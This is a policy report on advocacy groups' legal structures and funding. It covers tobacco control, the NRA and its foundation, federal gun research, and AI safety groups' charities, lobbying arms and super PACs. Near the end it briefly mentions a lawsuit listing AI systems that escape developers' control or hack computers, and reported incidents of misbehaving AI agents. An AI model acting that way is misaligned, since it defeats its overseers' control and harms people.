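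Lawsuits later forced the cigarette companies to release their internal papers. White and Bero examined about 1,350 documents that mentioned ASSIST and found 166 on how to oppose it. They could not tell whether they had found every important document, but several they found plainly state the purpose of opposing ASSIST. A 1993 Philip Morris plan called for investigating ASSIST as part of an effort to "erode credibility of opponents over the long term."

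A December 1994 Tobacco Institute paper explains why the industry wanted to complain to the federal health department's inspector general. Under the ordinary rules for government contracts, a group that misspent money on lobbying would probably only have to pay it back, and an outsider might not be able to bring a case. But anyone could complain to the inspector general, and the Institute thought it could arrange for dozens of people to do so while its allies in Congress applied pressure.

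The paper also reported that in 1994 the industry helped get an amendment attached to a federal contracting bill that, for the first time, barred groups from using federal contract money to lobby local governments. The rule took effect on October 1, 1995. Less than three weeks later, the Minnesota Grocers Association, an ally of the industry, accused ASSIST groups of unlawful lobbying. But the rule applied only to new contracts, and ASSIST's dated from 1991, so the groups had not broken it.

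In Washington, the owner of a small chain of tobacco shops filed the complaint, and the Tobacco Institute paid his legal fees. A public relations consultant preparing the press conference told the Institute, "My intent is to suggest abuse without actually claiming it." Another consultant in Washington wrote that the aim was to have a "chilling effect" on the activists and eventually to cut back their publicly funded programs. White and Bero did not try to measure how far these plans succeeded.

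### The effect on advocates

Bialous and colleagues interviewed the ASSIST project managers in all 17 states and concluded that the complaints had a temporary chilling effect on policy work in the four states where the industry filed them. Managers in 11 states reported some self-censorship, so at least seven of those states had faced no formal complaint. The interviews depended on what managers remembered and were willing to admit, and they don't show which campaigns the managers dropped.

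In November 1995 Briant told the tobacco companies that Minnesota had put the whole ASSIST project on hold while it investigated, and that the health department was withholding grants it had already approved. The ethics board did not rule until the following February, and the only violation it found was the undisclosed $40.

Individuals could also face legal costs. Young had checked Colorado law and taken legal advice before helping to plan the tax campaign. He still faced a possible $50,000 legal bill, because the state attorney general agreed to defend him only after his own lawyer threatened to sue her office. The tax had 72 percent support in a 1993 poll but won only 40 percent of the vote in November 1994. The complaints may have hurt it, but the industry also spent more than $5 million against it, mostly on television and radio ads.

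States that knew to expect records requests and lobbying complaints did better. When Maine received a records request in November 1996, health officials invited television crews to film them searching through boxes, and the local press treated the request as an attempt to obstruct the officials' work. A lawyer then accused the program of illegal lobbying in a letter to the state attorney general. ASSIST's national staff had collected the earlier complaints and could show that this one repeated them. A month later the attorney general's office rejected every charge.

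Advocates in New York made the same kind of complaint against the industry. In 1998 they used the Tobacco Institute's own budget to accuse it of hiding its spending on a state bill to override local smoking laws. The Institute admitted that it had failed to report $443,072 in lobbying expenses for 1995, compared with about $40 that the Minnesota group had failed to disclose.

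## Adding an election arm and governing several organizations: gun policy

Cigarette companies' complaints against tobacco-control groups turned up only small violations. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the best-known American gun-rights group, did much worse when two attorneys general examined its finances. Like the Sierra Club, the NRA had divided its work among linked organizations. But its board failed to control its executives, and one of the attorneys general accused the board of its linked charity of failing to protect the charity's money.

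### How the two sides built their organizations

Two Union veterans founded the NRA in November 1871 to improve Americans' marksmanship. It is now a social-welfare organization that sells memberships, trains gun owners and lobbies. In 1975 it set up the Institute for Legislative Action to run its lobbying. Because the NRA could lobby freely, the Institute could be a division of it and did not need its own tax status.

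The NRA's PAC, the Political Victory Fund, followed in 1976. It grades candidates and gives them money. The NRA needed a separate fund for the contributions because federal law bars corporations, including nonprofit ones, from contributing to candidates for Congress or President.

The NRA Foundation, a charity, was founded in 1990. In a lawsuit it filed against the Foundation in January 2026, the NRA (2026) explained that it does a good deal of charitable work, such as teaching children about gun safety, and that the Foundation's purpose was to let donors deduct gifts that paid for this work. NRA employees raised the money, largely at local "Friends of NRA" events that have brought in about $1.2 billion since 1993. The tax lawyer Kaufman (2013) mentions in *A Rant About the Implications of an IRS Scandal* that the NRA also has other charities under it.

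Gun-control groups started with lobbying and election work. Handgun Control Inc. began as a lobbying group in 1974, under another name, and added an educational charity in 1983. In 2001 both organizations were renamed after Sarah Brady, who chaired them, and her husband James, the White House press secretary wounded in the 1981 attempt on President Reagan's life.

Everytown for Gun Safety formed in 2014, when a mayors' group that Michael Bloomberg had co-founded joined with Moms Demand Action, a volunteer network. Former Representative Gabrielle Giffords, who survived a shooting in 2011, started a lobbying organization and a super PAC with her husband, Mark Kelly, in 2013. In 2016 they gained an established charity by joining with a legal center that California lawyers had founded in 1993.

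| Group | Lobbying | Charity | Elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRA | NRA, through its Institute for Legislative Action | NRA Foundation, renamed the 1791 Foundation in 2026 | NRA Political Victory Fund |
| Brady | Brady Campaign, formerly Handgun Control Inc. | Brady Center, formerly the Center to Prevent Handgun Violence | Brady PAC |
| Everytown | Everytown for Gun Safety Action Fund | Everytown for Gun Safety Support Fund | Everytown for Gun Safety Victory Fund |
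| Giffords | Giffords | Giffords Law Center | Giffords PAC |

The two sides have similar formal structures, but they raised money differently. The NRA already had a large dues-paying membership when it set up its PAC, while Everytown began with a $50 million pledge from Bloomberg. That matters because traditional PACs, such as the NRA's Political Victory Fund and the Sierra Club's political committee, depend on capped gifts from members, whereas a super PAC suits a movement with a few rich supporters.

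### What an election arm adds

A lobbyist can tell a senator that a bill is good policy or that voters like it. If her organization also has an election arm, the senator knows that his vote may bring him campaign money or an opponent. The Political Victory Fund's letter grades put similar pressure on legislators even when the Fund spends nothing, because many gun owners vote by them. A charity may not rate candidates, so it cannot publish such grades.

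A PAC's contributions to candidates are modest. If a PAC gave the maximum, $5,000 for the primary and $5,000 for the general election, to one candidate in each of the 435 House districts, it would spend $4.35 million. In 2016, the NRA spent about $30 million to help one candidate, Donald Trump, nearly all of it on advertising and other work legally independent of his campaign.

Since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010, a social-welfare organization has been able to pay for such advertising itself. It generally does not have to publish its donors' names, which Kaufman considers the main attraction of the status for political groups. So a movement that already has a social-welfare organization needs a PAC only if it wants to give money to federal candidates, and a super PAC only if it wants to make elections its main activity.

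Virginia's 2019 election shows what gun-control groups hoped to gain. Everytown spent about $2.5 million on the state's legislative races, several times what the NRA spent there, even though the NRA is based in Virginia. Democrats won both chambers, and the next year they required background checks on all gun sales. Everytown's spending was only part of the reason, because Virginia was already moving toward the Democrats and a court had redrawn some districts in their favor. But the new majority passed laws that the old one had refused to consider despite lobbying.

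Election work can also lose a movement allies. The NRA used to support many rural Democrats, but it now supports Republicans almost exclusively. Democrats who expect the NRA to oppose them however they vote have little reason to listen to its lobbyists.

### Sharing staff, lists and money

Linked organizations usually share an office and some employees, and each has to pay for what it uses.

Suppose a policy expert earns $100,000 and spends 60 percent of her time on the charity's research, 30 percent on lobbying for the social-welfare organization and 10 percent raising money for its PAC. The charity should pay $60,000 of her salary and the social-welfare organization the other $40,000, including the $10,000 for PAC work, because it may cover its PAC's running and fundraising costs. If the charity paid her whole salary, it would be spending $30,000 on lobbying, which counts toward its lobbying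 limit, and $10,000 on election work, which the law forbids. Time sheets are the only practical way to show that the charity didn't pay for the other organizations' work.

Paget notes that charities may rent their mailing lists to other organizations and to candidates at fair market value, with some restrictions. If a list of 100,000 names would rent for $10,000 and a charity gives it to a super PAC for free, the charity has in effect donated $10,000.

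A social-welfare organization can give money to a charity fairly freely, but the charity's grants to a social-welfare organization are still subject to the limits on the charity's own lobbying and campaigning.

A super PAC cannot legally coordinate its spending with candidates, so a group has to be careful about who works on it. A lobbyist who meets a senator every week may learn what he plans to say in his advertisements. If she also helps plan the super PAC's advertisements, its spending may no longer count as independent. Many groups therefore assign lobbying and super PAC work to different people and have a written policy against passing on candidates' plans.

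Donors to social-welfare organizations used to worry that large gifts might be subject to gift tax. Kaufman recounts that in 2011 the IRS was found to have opened five audits on this question, and that it dropped them within months, after Congress protested. Congress exempted such gifts in 2015.

### New York's case against the NRA

Letitia James, New York's attorney general, had authority over the NRA because it is incorporated in her state. She began investigating in April 2019, shortly after The Trace and The New Yorker reported that top executives had benefited from arrangements costing the NRA millions of dollars (The Trace, 2024). In August 2020 she sued to dissolve the organization.

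The NRA filed for bankruptcy in January 2021 and tried to reorganize in Texas, but a federal court there ruled that it had not filed in good faith. In 2022 the New York trial judge, Joel Cohen, dismissed James's demand to dissolve the NRA. He let her pursue claims that executives had breached their fiduciary duty to act in the organization's interest and not their own, as Nonprofit Issues' *NY AG May Not Sue to Dissolve National Rifle Association* explains.

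The main defendant was Wayne LaPierre, who had run the NRA for more than 30 years and resigned just before the trial. The Tactical Wire's *New York AG Issues Statement on Trial Win Against NRA* (2024) reprints James's summary of the evidence. The NRA had paid for LaPierre's private flights to the Bahamas with family and friends and for mosquito treatment at his house. Its largest vendor had sent more than $4 million in invoices without details, including for executives' travel. Wilson Phillips, the former chief financial officer, had a contract worth $360,000 a year after he left, for a job that required no work.

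In February 2024 the jury found that LaPierre had cost the NRA $5.4 million. He had already repaid a little over $1 million, so he owed about $4.35 million. Phillips owed $2 million. The jury also held the NRA itself liable for mismanaging charitable funds, failing to protect whistleblowers and making false statements in its regulatory filings.

The NRA said the verdict confirmed that insiders and vendors had victimized it, according to *NRA Responds To New York Trial Verdict* (2024) in its own magazine, American Rifleman. That is partly right, since the two executives must repay the NRA, not the state. But the jury also blamed the organization, and insiders could hardly have spent its money this way for years if the board had been checking the bills.

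Cohen's remedies in 2024 concentrated on the board. He ordered 13 reforms and refused seven others James requested, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Court Rules NRA Must Undertake Reforms* (2024). He barred people who had sat on the audit committee between 2014 and 2022 from returning to it. The NRA must also tell its members each year what its leaders spend on first-class travel, and look for newer candidates for its 76-member board. But he declined to appoint an outside monitor, and he banned LaPierre for ten years instead of the lifetime ban James had sought, according to American Rifleman's *Court Rules No Financial Monitor For NRA* (2024).

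LaPierre appealed, arguing that James had sued him in retaliation for his speech. He had some reason to suspect hostility, because James had called the NRA a "terrorist organization" while running for office in 2018. The New York Appellate Division unanimously rejected his argument in *People of the State of New York v. National Rifle Association* (2026). The judges noted that public reports of wrongdoing came before the investigation, which then found ample evidence. LaPierre did not dispute the jury's findings on appeal.

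The Sierra Club, by contrast, was penalized before any finding against it. James may have been unfriendly to the NRA, but she had invoices as evidence. The NRA's membership and revenue also collapsed after the revelations of 2019, and it spent far less on politics and its core programs.

### The District of Columbia's case over the Foundation

The NRA Foundation is incorporated in the District of Columbia. The District's attorney general, Karl Racine, sued the foundation and the NRA on August 6, 2020, the same day James filed her suit. He accused the NRA of using the charity to get through its own financial troubles.

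*AG Racine Sues NRA Foundation for Diverting Charitable Funds*, from the Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia, alleges that the Foundation lent the NRA $5 million in 2017, although the Foundation's board knew the NRA was short of money, and another $5 million in 2018. The Foundation allegedly later agreed to let the NRA repay other debts first. When Racine sued, the NRA still owed $5 million.

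The Foundation also paid the NRA to run it, because it had no staff. In 2018 the NRA raised these fees by nearly $5.9 million, including $4 million to be paid at once. The trustees approved the increase after meeting for less than 50 minutes, without documents showing that the money would pay for charitable work.

The Foundation's governance explains why they didn't object. Under its 1990 bylaws, the NRA's board elected most of the trustees, and a majority of the trustees had to be NRA directors. Anyone who sat on both boards had to decide, as a trustee, whether lending $5 million to the NRA was safe, while also being responsible, as a director, for keeping the NRA solvent. An independent charity with money to invest would have had little reason to lend it to a struggling lobbying group.

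The parties settled in April 2024 without any admission of liability. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Consent Judgment* (2024) gives detailed rules for dealings between the two organizations:

| Dealing | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|
| Grants to the NRA | A written application with a budget for each program, a signed agreement, proof of spending, and the return of unused or misused money |
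| Loans of $250,000 or more | Approval under a conflict-of-interest policy, with written reasons; on repayment, the NRA must certify that it did not use the money for lobbying or campaigns |
| Shared staff, offices and equipment | A written agreement that lists the services and the method of dividing their cost, reviewed every two years |
| Any deal in which trustees have a conflict | A decision by the other trustees that the deal is fair and in the Foundation's interest, with written reasons |

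The Foundation also had to create an audit committee and train its trustees every year. The settlement expires on December 31, 2026, or four months later if the Foundation missed an early deadline for adopting the new policies.

These rules would be useful to any pair of linked organizations, although the one on loans is weaker than it looks because the NRA certifies how it used a loan only when it repays it, long after the money has been spent. The charity would be safer if it required the borrower to name the loan's purpose in advance and keep the money in a separate account.

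Both sides claimed to have won. NRA-ILA's *NRA Scores Legal Victory in Dispute with DC Attorney General* (2024), from the NRA's lobbying institute, emphasized that there were no fines or penalties. *Attorney General Schwalb Forces NRA Foundation Reform*, from the Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia, explains that the District's nonprofit law did not allow any. Their absence is therefore weak evidence about the merits. The office also notes that the NRA repaid the loans only after the lawsuit began. No court ruled on the charges, so they remain allegations, but the settlement directly addresses the board's lack of independence.

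### The NRA sues its foundation

By 2026 the Foundation was independent enough to fight the NRA in court. NRA members had been voting LaPierre's allies off the NRA's board since 2023, and his critics gained a majority in 2025. The NRA alleges that the losing faction still controlled the Foundation and rewrote its rules to stay in power. Most of the changes were made at a meeting on August 23, 2025. Under the new rules, trustees choose their own successors and the NRA's board has no say.

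The gun-rights news site Bearing Arms (2026) reported that the Foundation confirmed this change in a court filing. The NRA argues that the trustees adopted it unlawfully, without giving proper notice of the meetings. The 2024 settlement left the Foundation free to amend its bylaws if it followed the proper procedure.

The dispute is over about $160 million that the NRA says donors gave for its charitable programs. It also says the Foundation now plans to cut off most of its support for the NRA and compete with it. The Foundation's 2024 annual report listed only $36.4 million as designated for the NRA, less than a quarter of the total. For the rest, the NRA has to rely on what donors understood when NRA staff asked them for money at events with "NRA" in the name. The Foundation, which has asked the court to dismiss the case, says that it is upholding its fiduciary duties and that the claims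 have no merit (Bearing Arms, 2026).

In June 2026 the Foundation renamed itself the 1791 Foundation, according to the gun-rights writer John Petrolino's *NRA Foundation Rebrands Itself to 1791 Foundation* (2026). On June 24 a federal judge let the NRA's trademark claims proceed, along with a claim that the Foundation was misusing the NRA's name in web addresses. She dismissed the claims about the money and the bylaws, leaving them to the District's local courts because they raised new questions of local law. The Foundation then countersued, according to Petrolino's *NRA and Foundation Feud Levels Up* (2026). By early July the NRA had refiled the dismissed claims in the District's Superior Court, according to his *National Rifle Association Files Suit in D.C. Superior Court Against Foundation* (2026), and no court had decided who was entitled to the $160 million.

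These disputes were mainly about governance, not tax law. In New York, the jury found self-dealing by executives, which a weak board had allowed to continue. In the District, the charge was that a charity's board did what its parent organization wanted. The 2026 dispute is about who controls the charity when the two boards disagree. Tax law had given the NRA a reason to keep tens of millions of dollars in a separate charity, but state and local nonprofit law governed how the boards oversaw that money.

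The District's case and the NRA's lawsuit also show two risks in choosing a charity's board. Trustees may give the lobbying organization whatever it asks for if it appoints all of them, or turn against it, even though its supporters gave the money, if they appoint themselves. A charity can guard against both by having independent trustees decide on loans and fees, and by requiring in its founding documents that the lobbying organization consent to any change in how trustees are chosen. Written restrictions on large gifts would settle most arguments about what the donors wanted.

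### Congress and gun research, 1996–2019

Even if a movement keeps good accounts, critics can still call its research advocacy. In 1996 that charge ended most federal funding for research on gun injuries, although the researchers had not broken any lobbying rule.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public-health agency, was spending about $2.6 million a year on such research through its injury center. The best-known study it funded appeared in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1993. Arthur Kellermann and colleagues compared 388 people killed in their homes with neighbors of the same sex, race and approximate age. After adjusting for differences such as drug use and previous violence in the home, they found that the odds of being killed at home were 2.7 times as high where someone kept a gun.

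The NRA and its allies in Congress wanted to abolish the CDC's injury center. They settled for cutting $2.6 million from its budget, exactly what it had spent on gun research, and Congress then reserved that sum for work on brain injuries. Representative Jay Dickey of Arkansas also added a sentence to the 1997 budget law saying that no injury-prevention money at the CDC "may be used to advocate or promote gun control."

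The sentence does not mention research, so the CDC could legally have continued funding it. But the agency had just lost money over the subject, and its officials could not tell what "promote" covered. If a study found that waiting periods reduced suicides, a hostile congressman might say that publishing it promoted waiting periods. The agency went on counting gun deaths but paid for very little research into preventing them. Congress extended the restriction to the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, in the 2012 budget.

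Critics of the research had a reasonable case. Mark Rosenberg, who soon became the injury center's director, told The Washington Post in 1994 that he wanted people to see guns the way they had come to see cigarettes, as "dirty, deadly and banned." CDC money also helped pay for a newsletter that suggested picketing gun manufacturers, and gun owners could fairly object to their taxes funding that.

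They had scientific objections too. A woman may buy a gun because she fears a violent former husband. If he kills her, she appears in the figures as a gun owner who died at home, even though the gun did not cause her death. Kellermann's adjustments could correct for this only to the extent that the researchers knew about the danger she was in.

But a flawed study is a reason to do a better one, and Congress made better studies much harder to do. It could have ended the newsletter's grant or asked for stricter review of proposals without taking away the money for every gun study. An unwelcome finding also doesn't become advocacy just because one side in a political fight uses it. The charge of advocacy was fair against the newsletter and some of Rosenberg's remarks, but weak against the research program as a whole.

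Dickey came to regret the result. In 2012 he and Rosenberg, by then friends, wrote in The Washington Post that the government should pay for gun research, and noted that research had cut road deaths without banning cars. Congress stated in 2018 that the CDC could study the causes of gun violence, but it provided no money for this until December 2019, when it gave the CDC and the National Institutes of Health $12.5 million each for 2020. It kept Dickey's sentence in the law.

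## What AI safety groups copied and where the comparison fails

AI safety groups use the same legal forms as the Sierra Club, the tobacco-control groups and both sides of the gun debate. Their charities do research, their social-welfare organizations lobby, and their super PACs spend on elections. But AI safety groups have few dues-paying members and rely heavily on a small number of large donors, one of which is an AI company.

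### The charities and their lobbying arms

The Center for AI Safety, a research charity in San Francisco, is best known for a 2023 statement in which leading researchers and AI executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its Action Fund, a social-welfare organization, was founded that year and does the lobbying. The Action Fund's 2024 tax return, republished by the data site Siviq, shows spending of $2.39 million, including $501,237 on outside lobbyists. In 2024 it co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, which the governor vetoed.

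A charity could not have done this safely. With the same budget, a charity that had made the 501(h) election could have spent about $270,000 on lobbying:

$225,000 + 0.05 × ($2,394,762 − $1,500,000) = $269,738

The Action Fund paid outside lobbyists 186 percent of that amount, not counting its own staff's time. A charity that spent as much would have owed about $58,000 in tax for the year, and would have lost its charitable status if it had kept lobbying at that rate.

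The Action Fund has little internal oversight. It has no members to elect its board, which had only two voting directors in 2024, one of them independent. If one director has a conflict of interest, the other must decide alone. The Action Fund also reported having no related organization. That can be correct even though Dan Hendrycks leads both the Center and the Action Fund, because the IRS test is legal control. But it suggests that the two groups work together because of who runs them, not because their bylaws require it. That cooperation can break down when the people change, as the NRA's quarrel with its foundation shows.

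The Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes its purpose on its tax return as reducing "societal-scale risks" from AI, but its website puts American leadership in AI and national security first, probably because more members of Congress care about those.

Other groups also pair a charity with a social-welfare organization. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* (Eevee🔹, 2025), a post on a forum for effective altruists, quotes Tristan Williams's notes on how several of them raise money. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies in Washington, received large grants from Open Philanthropy for both its social-welfare organization and its charity. The Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models, received a very large gift from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. It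 has a social-welfare arm and also funds other groups, including Encode, which Sneha Revanur started as a high-school student.

In this table, "by" marks a year in which the organization already existed.

| Organization | Kind | Founded | Closest earlier pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Charity | 2022 | American Cancer Society |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Social-welfare organization | 2023 | The Society's Cancer Action Network |
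| Future of Life Institute | Charity | 2014 | Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, as a funder of other groups |
| Its lobbying arm | Social-welfare organization | By 2025 | The Society's Cancer Action Network |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Social-welfare organization | By 2024 | Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights |
| Its charity | Charity | By 2025 | American Nonsmokers' Rights Foundation |
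| Encode | Advocacy group | 2020 | State tobacco coalitions that lived on outside grants |
| Public First Action | Social-welfare organization | 2025 | Everytown, which began with one very large donor |
| Public First, Jobs and Democracy, Defending Our Values | Super PACs | By 2026 | Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC |

### Public First Action and its super PACs

Former Representatives Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, formed Public First Action in 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Public First Action*. By then, OpenAI's president and technology investors had funded the launch of Leading the Future, a super PAC network that supports lighter AI regulation.

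Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave Public First Action $20 million in February (Anthropic, 2026). Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, a quarter of it in the previous ten days. Anthropic announced another $20 million in July (Anthropic, 2026), which puts the total above $100 million and Anthropic's share at no more than about 40 percent.

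Anthropic gave both gifts for public education and policy work, on the condition that the group not use them to influence any candidate's election. Goetz and Brady's objection that money is interchangeable applies here too, because a gift with this restriction can still raise the amount the group may spend on elections. Suppose Public First Action spends $60 million from other donors. On the most permissive reading of the "not primary" rule, its campaign work must stay below half of that, or $30 million. If it also spends $40 million from Anthropic on public education, its total spending rises to $100 million and the limit on campaign work to $50 million. The group may then spend up to $20 million more on elections, even though none of Anthropic's money goes to them. Nobody has shown that Public First Action came near such a limit.

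The group has also passed money from unnamed donors to its super PACs. When Anthropic had made only its first gift, Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that at least $5.5 million had reached the super PACs this way. This is legal but awkward for a group that wants AI companies to be more transparent. Leading the Future discloses its own donors, although it funds a social-welfare organization that doesn't.

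The two networks together spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing a single candidate for Congress, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law.

By November 6, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026), a guide to the groups involved. Those that favored regulation spent $44.4 million, and those close to the industry spent $27.9 million. The $44.4 million includes spending by groups outside the Public First network, some of which care more about who controls AI than about catastrophic risk.

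The Democrats Public First's network backed won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, while most of the Republicans it backed lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so party explains those results at least as well as AI does. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. White (2026) likewise argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the AI and cryptocurrency super PACs, taken together, won races they were always going to win, and that most of their money in competitive races went to losers.

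### Copying or legal advice?

A founder's statement would be the best evidence that an AI safety group deliberately copied the Sierra Club or Everytown. The group's choice of legal forms is poor evidence, because every movement has the same ones available under the tax code. If a client wanted deductible gifts, unlimited lobbying and election spending, a lawyer who had never heard of the Grand Canyon advertisements would still tell her to set up several organizations. The Supreme Court pointed charities toward the two-organization structure in 1983.

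The people involved seem to see passing gifts through a social-welfare organization as routine. Public First Action's largest disclosed individual donor, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Transformer that the practice "seems pretty standard."

Choices that the law leaves open are better evidence of copying. No law requires a super PAC network to have one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans. Fairshake used this structure in the 2024 elections, and Leading the Future and Public First both adopted it. Sledge describes Fairshake as the model for a new kind of corporate super PAC, which builds up a large fund to punish opponents and reward allies in both parties. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) also finds that large AI donors are closely following the cryptocurrency industry's example.

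Public First, the safety side's election arm, started months after Leading the Future to counter it. Its most likely model is therefore Leading the Future, which was itself following the cryptocurrency industry. This is uncertain, because the two networks may have hired consultants who gave similar advice. VentureBeat also reported on an AI safety super PAC in March 2024, so the idea is older than both networks.

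AI safety groups mostly lack the Sierra Club features that offered no tax advantage. The club's wilderness trips, its magazine and the members who elected its board gave it an income that did not depend on a few people's continued approval.

### The California suit

In November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Environmental charities had likewise sued polluters and agencies.

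The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. Swenson calls them online safety and consumer advocacy groups. None of the organizations in the table above joined the suit, so it is better evidence about the wider coalition against AI companies than about the groups that specialize in AI safety.

The complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and also calls the companies' conduct a public nuisance, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). It lists five practices as unlawful:

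- using AI systems to improve AI systems
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

Under California's law, a private group can sue only if it has lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. The plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other planned work because of the companies' AI models. The California Supreme Court accepted this kind of injury in a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna, although the US Supreme Court took a stricter view for federal courts in 2024. If the argument succeeds, the nonprofits can rely on their own injury to sue. That would ease the difficulty environmental charities had under the IRS's 1970 litigation guidelines, when they had to find a plaintiff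 with a private stake while promising to serve the public.

The plaintiffs' larger problem is that they have no specific statute to enforce. The environmental groups' best-known cases enforced laws such as the Clean Air Act, so a judge could compare an agency's conduct with what Congress had required. Congress has not banned the development of more powerful AI models. The nonprofits are asking a judge to halt the main business of several large companies under a general law about unfair business practices, and many judges would consider that a question for legislators.

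The tobacco lawsuits are somewhat encouraging for the plaintiffs. In the 1990s, state attorneys general sued the cigarette companies mainly under general laws, and in 1998 the companies agreed to a national settlement that restricted their advertising. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, and eight other states sued the company in October. The lawyer who filed the nonprofits' complaint, Matthew Platkin, is a former attorney general of New Jersey.

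A suit can also have effects before any ruling. In September, Florida asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models after that filing and would not resume until it had added safeguards. The filing may not have caused the pause, because OpenAI was also dealing with several incidents of its AI agents misbehaving. As of November 13, no court had ruled on the nonprofits' claims.

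### Few members and large donors

When large gifts stopped, the Sierra Club could ask its tens of thousands of members for more money. An AI safety group would have to recruit members before it could do the same.

The club's $9 dues would be roughly $90 in today's money. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund received $3.5 million in contributions in 2024, so it would need about 39,000 people paying $90 each to replace that money. That is close to the Sierra Club's membership when the IRS letter arrived. To replace Anthropic's $40 million, Public First Action would need about 444,000 people paying $90 each, nearly six times the club's membership in May 1969. Both groups would also need to spend some of the money on recruiting and serving those supporters.

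The Action Fund was not trying to raise money this way. Its income grew fivefold in 2024, yet it spent only $25,176 on fundraising and $164 on advertising. Most of the money therefore probably came from a few large gifts, although the public version of the return omits donors' names.

Williams's notes show how closely the groups' finances are connected. Open Philanthropy had funded both arms of Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Encode's larger grant came from the Future of Life Institute, which had itself received one enormous gift. If a single funder changed its mind, several groups could therefore be affected at once. Williams wrote his notes after another group, the Center for AI Policy, had shut down, and he argued that effective altruists were giving too little to this kind of advocacy.

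But these donors depend less on the deduction than the Sierra Club's did. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, none of it deductible as a charitable gift. Donors who believe that AI may kill everyone are unlikely to stop giving because the tax treatment gets worse. The IRS also cannot threaten to end the deduction for gifts to a social-welfare organization, because those gifts were never deductible as charitable gifts.

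That reply works less well for the charities. Since 2026, even donors with the highest incomes have saved at most 35 cents in federal tax for each deductible dollar. If such donors lost the deduction, each dollar they gave would cost them a full dollar instead of 65 cents, an increase of 54 percent. With the elasticity of 1 that Goetz and Brady used, their gifts would fall by about 35 percent. Private foundations would have more trouble still, because they face much stricter rules on giving to organizations that are not charities. A research charity that gets most of its income from foundations could lose that income even if the people who run them wanted to keep giving.

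Small gifts can still be useful even if they don't replace large ones. The Secure AI Project, a policy group, told Williams that it especially wanted individual donors, whatever amount they gave, because they would show broader support. A legislator may listen more closely to a group with 5,000 donors in her state than to one with a single rich donor in California, even if those 5,000 donors pay for only a tenth of their group's budget.

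Unions are another possible source of money. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that campaigns against candidates close to the AI industry, takes money from two teachers' unions as well as from AI-industry employees. The unions already have dues-paying members, but they also have their own priorities, such as jobs, and a group that relied on them would have to give those priorities some weight.

### Would the public take their side?

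More of the public favors limits on AI than these groups' small memberships suggest. In the November elections, voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Gage. She also cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote.

Some of those voters may not support AI safety groups. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, say it is unclear how strongly AI affected the results for Congress. More voters named other factors, including government corruption and the cost of living, than named AI. Someone who votes against a data center because she fears higher electricity bills may not care whether a research charity in San Francisco keeps its deductible gifts.

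The Sierra Club had an easier story to tell, because everyone knew the Grand Canyon and the club wanted to stop the government from flooding part of it. Many people would need to be told what an AI safety charity does before they could be angry on its behalf. Hostility to the AI industry could even hurt the charity, if its opponents could describe it as one more organization funded by technology money.

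The IRS looked bad in 1966 mostly because it warned donors before it had investigated. If the agency did the same to a charity that had just criticized an AI company, newspapers could report the timing without settling whether AI could cause human extinction. Journalists already got a similar story when OpenAI subpoenaed some of its nonprofit critics. A small research charity would probably get more sympathy than Public First Action, which has super PACs and unnamed donors.

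Sympathy alone would still bring in little money. The Sierra Club, which was already growing quickly, could sign up readers who admired its stand. A group without a membership program would have to create one while the publicity lasted.

### An AI company among the donors

Tobacco-control groups fought the cigarette companies with money from a health foundation, cancer charities and the government, so the two sides were clearly separate. In AI policy, by contrast, a company that builds some of the most powerful models has given $40 million to the best-known group lobbying for rules on such models.

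Campaign Legal Center, which works on campaign-finance reform, counts Anthropic's gifts as part of more than $180 million that AI companies and investors gave to political groups before the 2026 elections. It compares this spending with that of the oil and drug industries. On this view, the fight between the two networks is an argument within an industry about which rules will suit it.

Anthropic denies that the policies are for its own benefit. It said in February that effective rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that it wants transparency rules to cover only developers of the most powerful models, to avoid holding back smaller competitors. That is a fair answer to the charge that it wants to keep out newcomers, but a weaker one to the suspicion that rules might help it against its large rivals, since a company that already does the required testing would pay less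 to comply.

A company can support a good rule for selfish reasons, however. Philip Morris backed the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes. Its competitors complained that the law's limits on advertising would protect the market leader, and some public-health advocates distrusted the law for the same reason. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids supported it anyway, but the group did not depend on Philip Morris for its budget.

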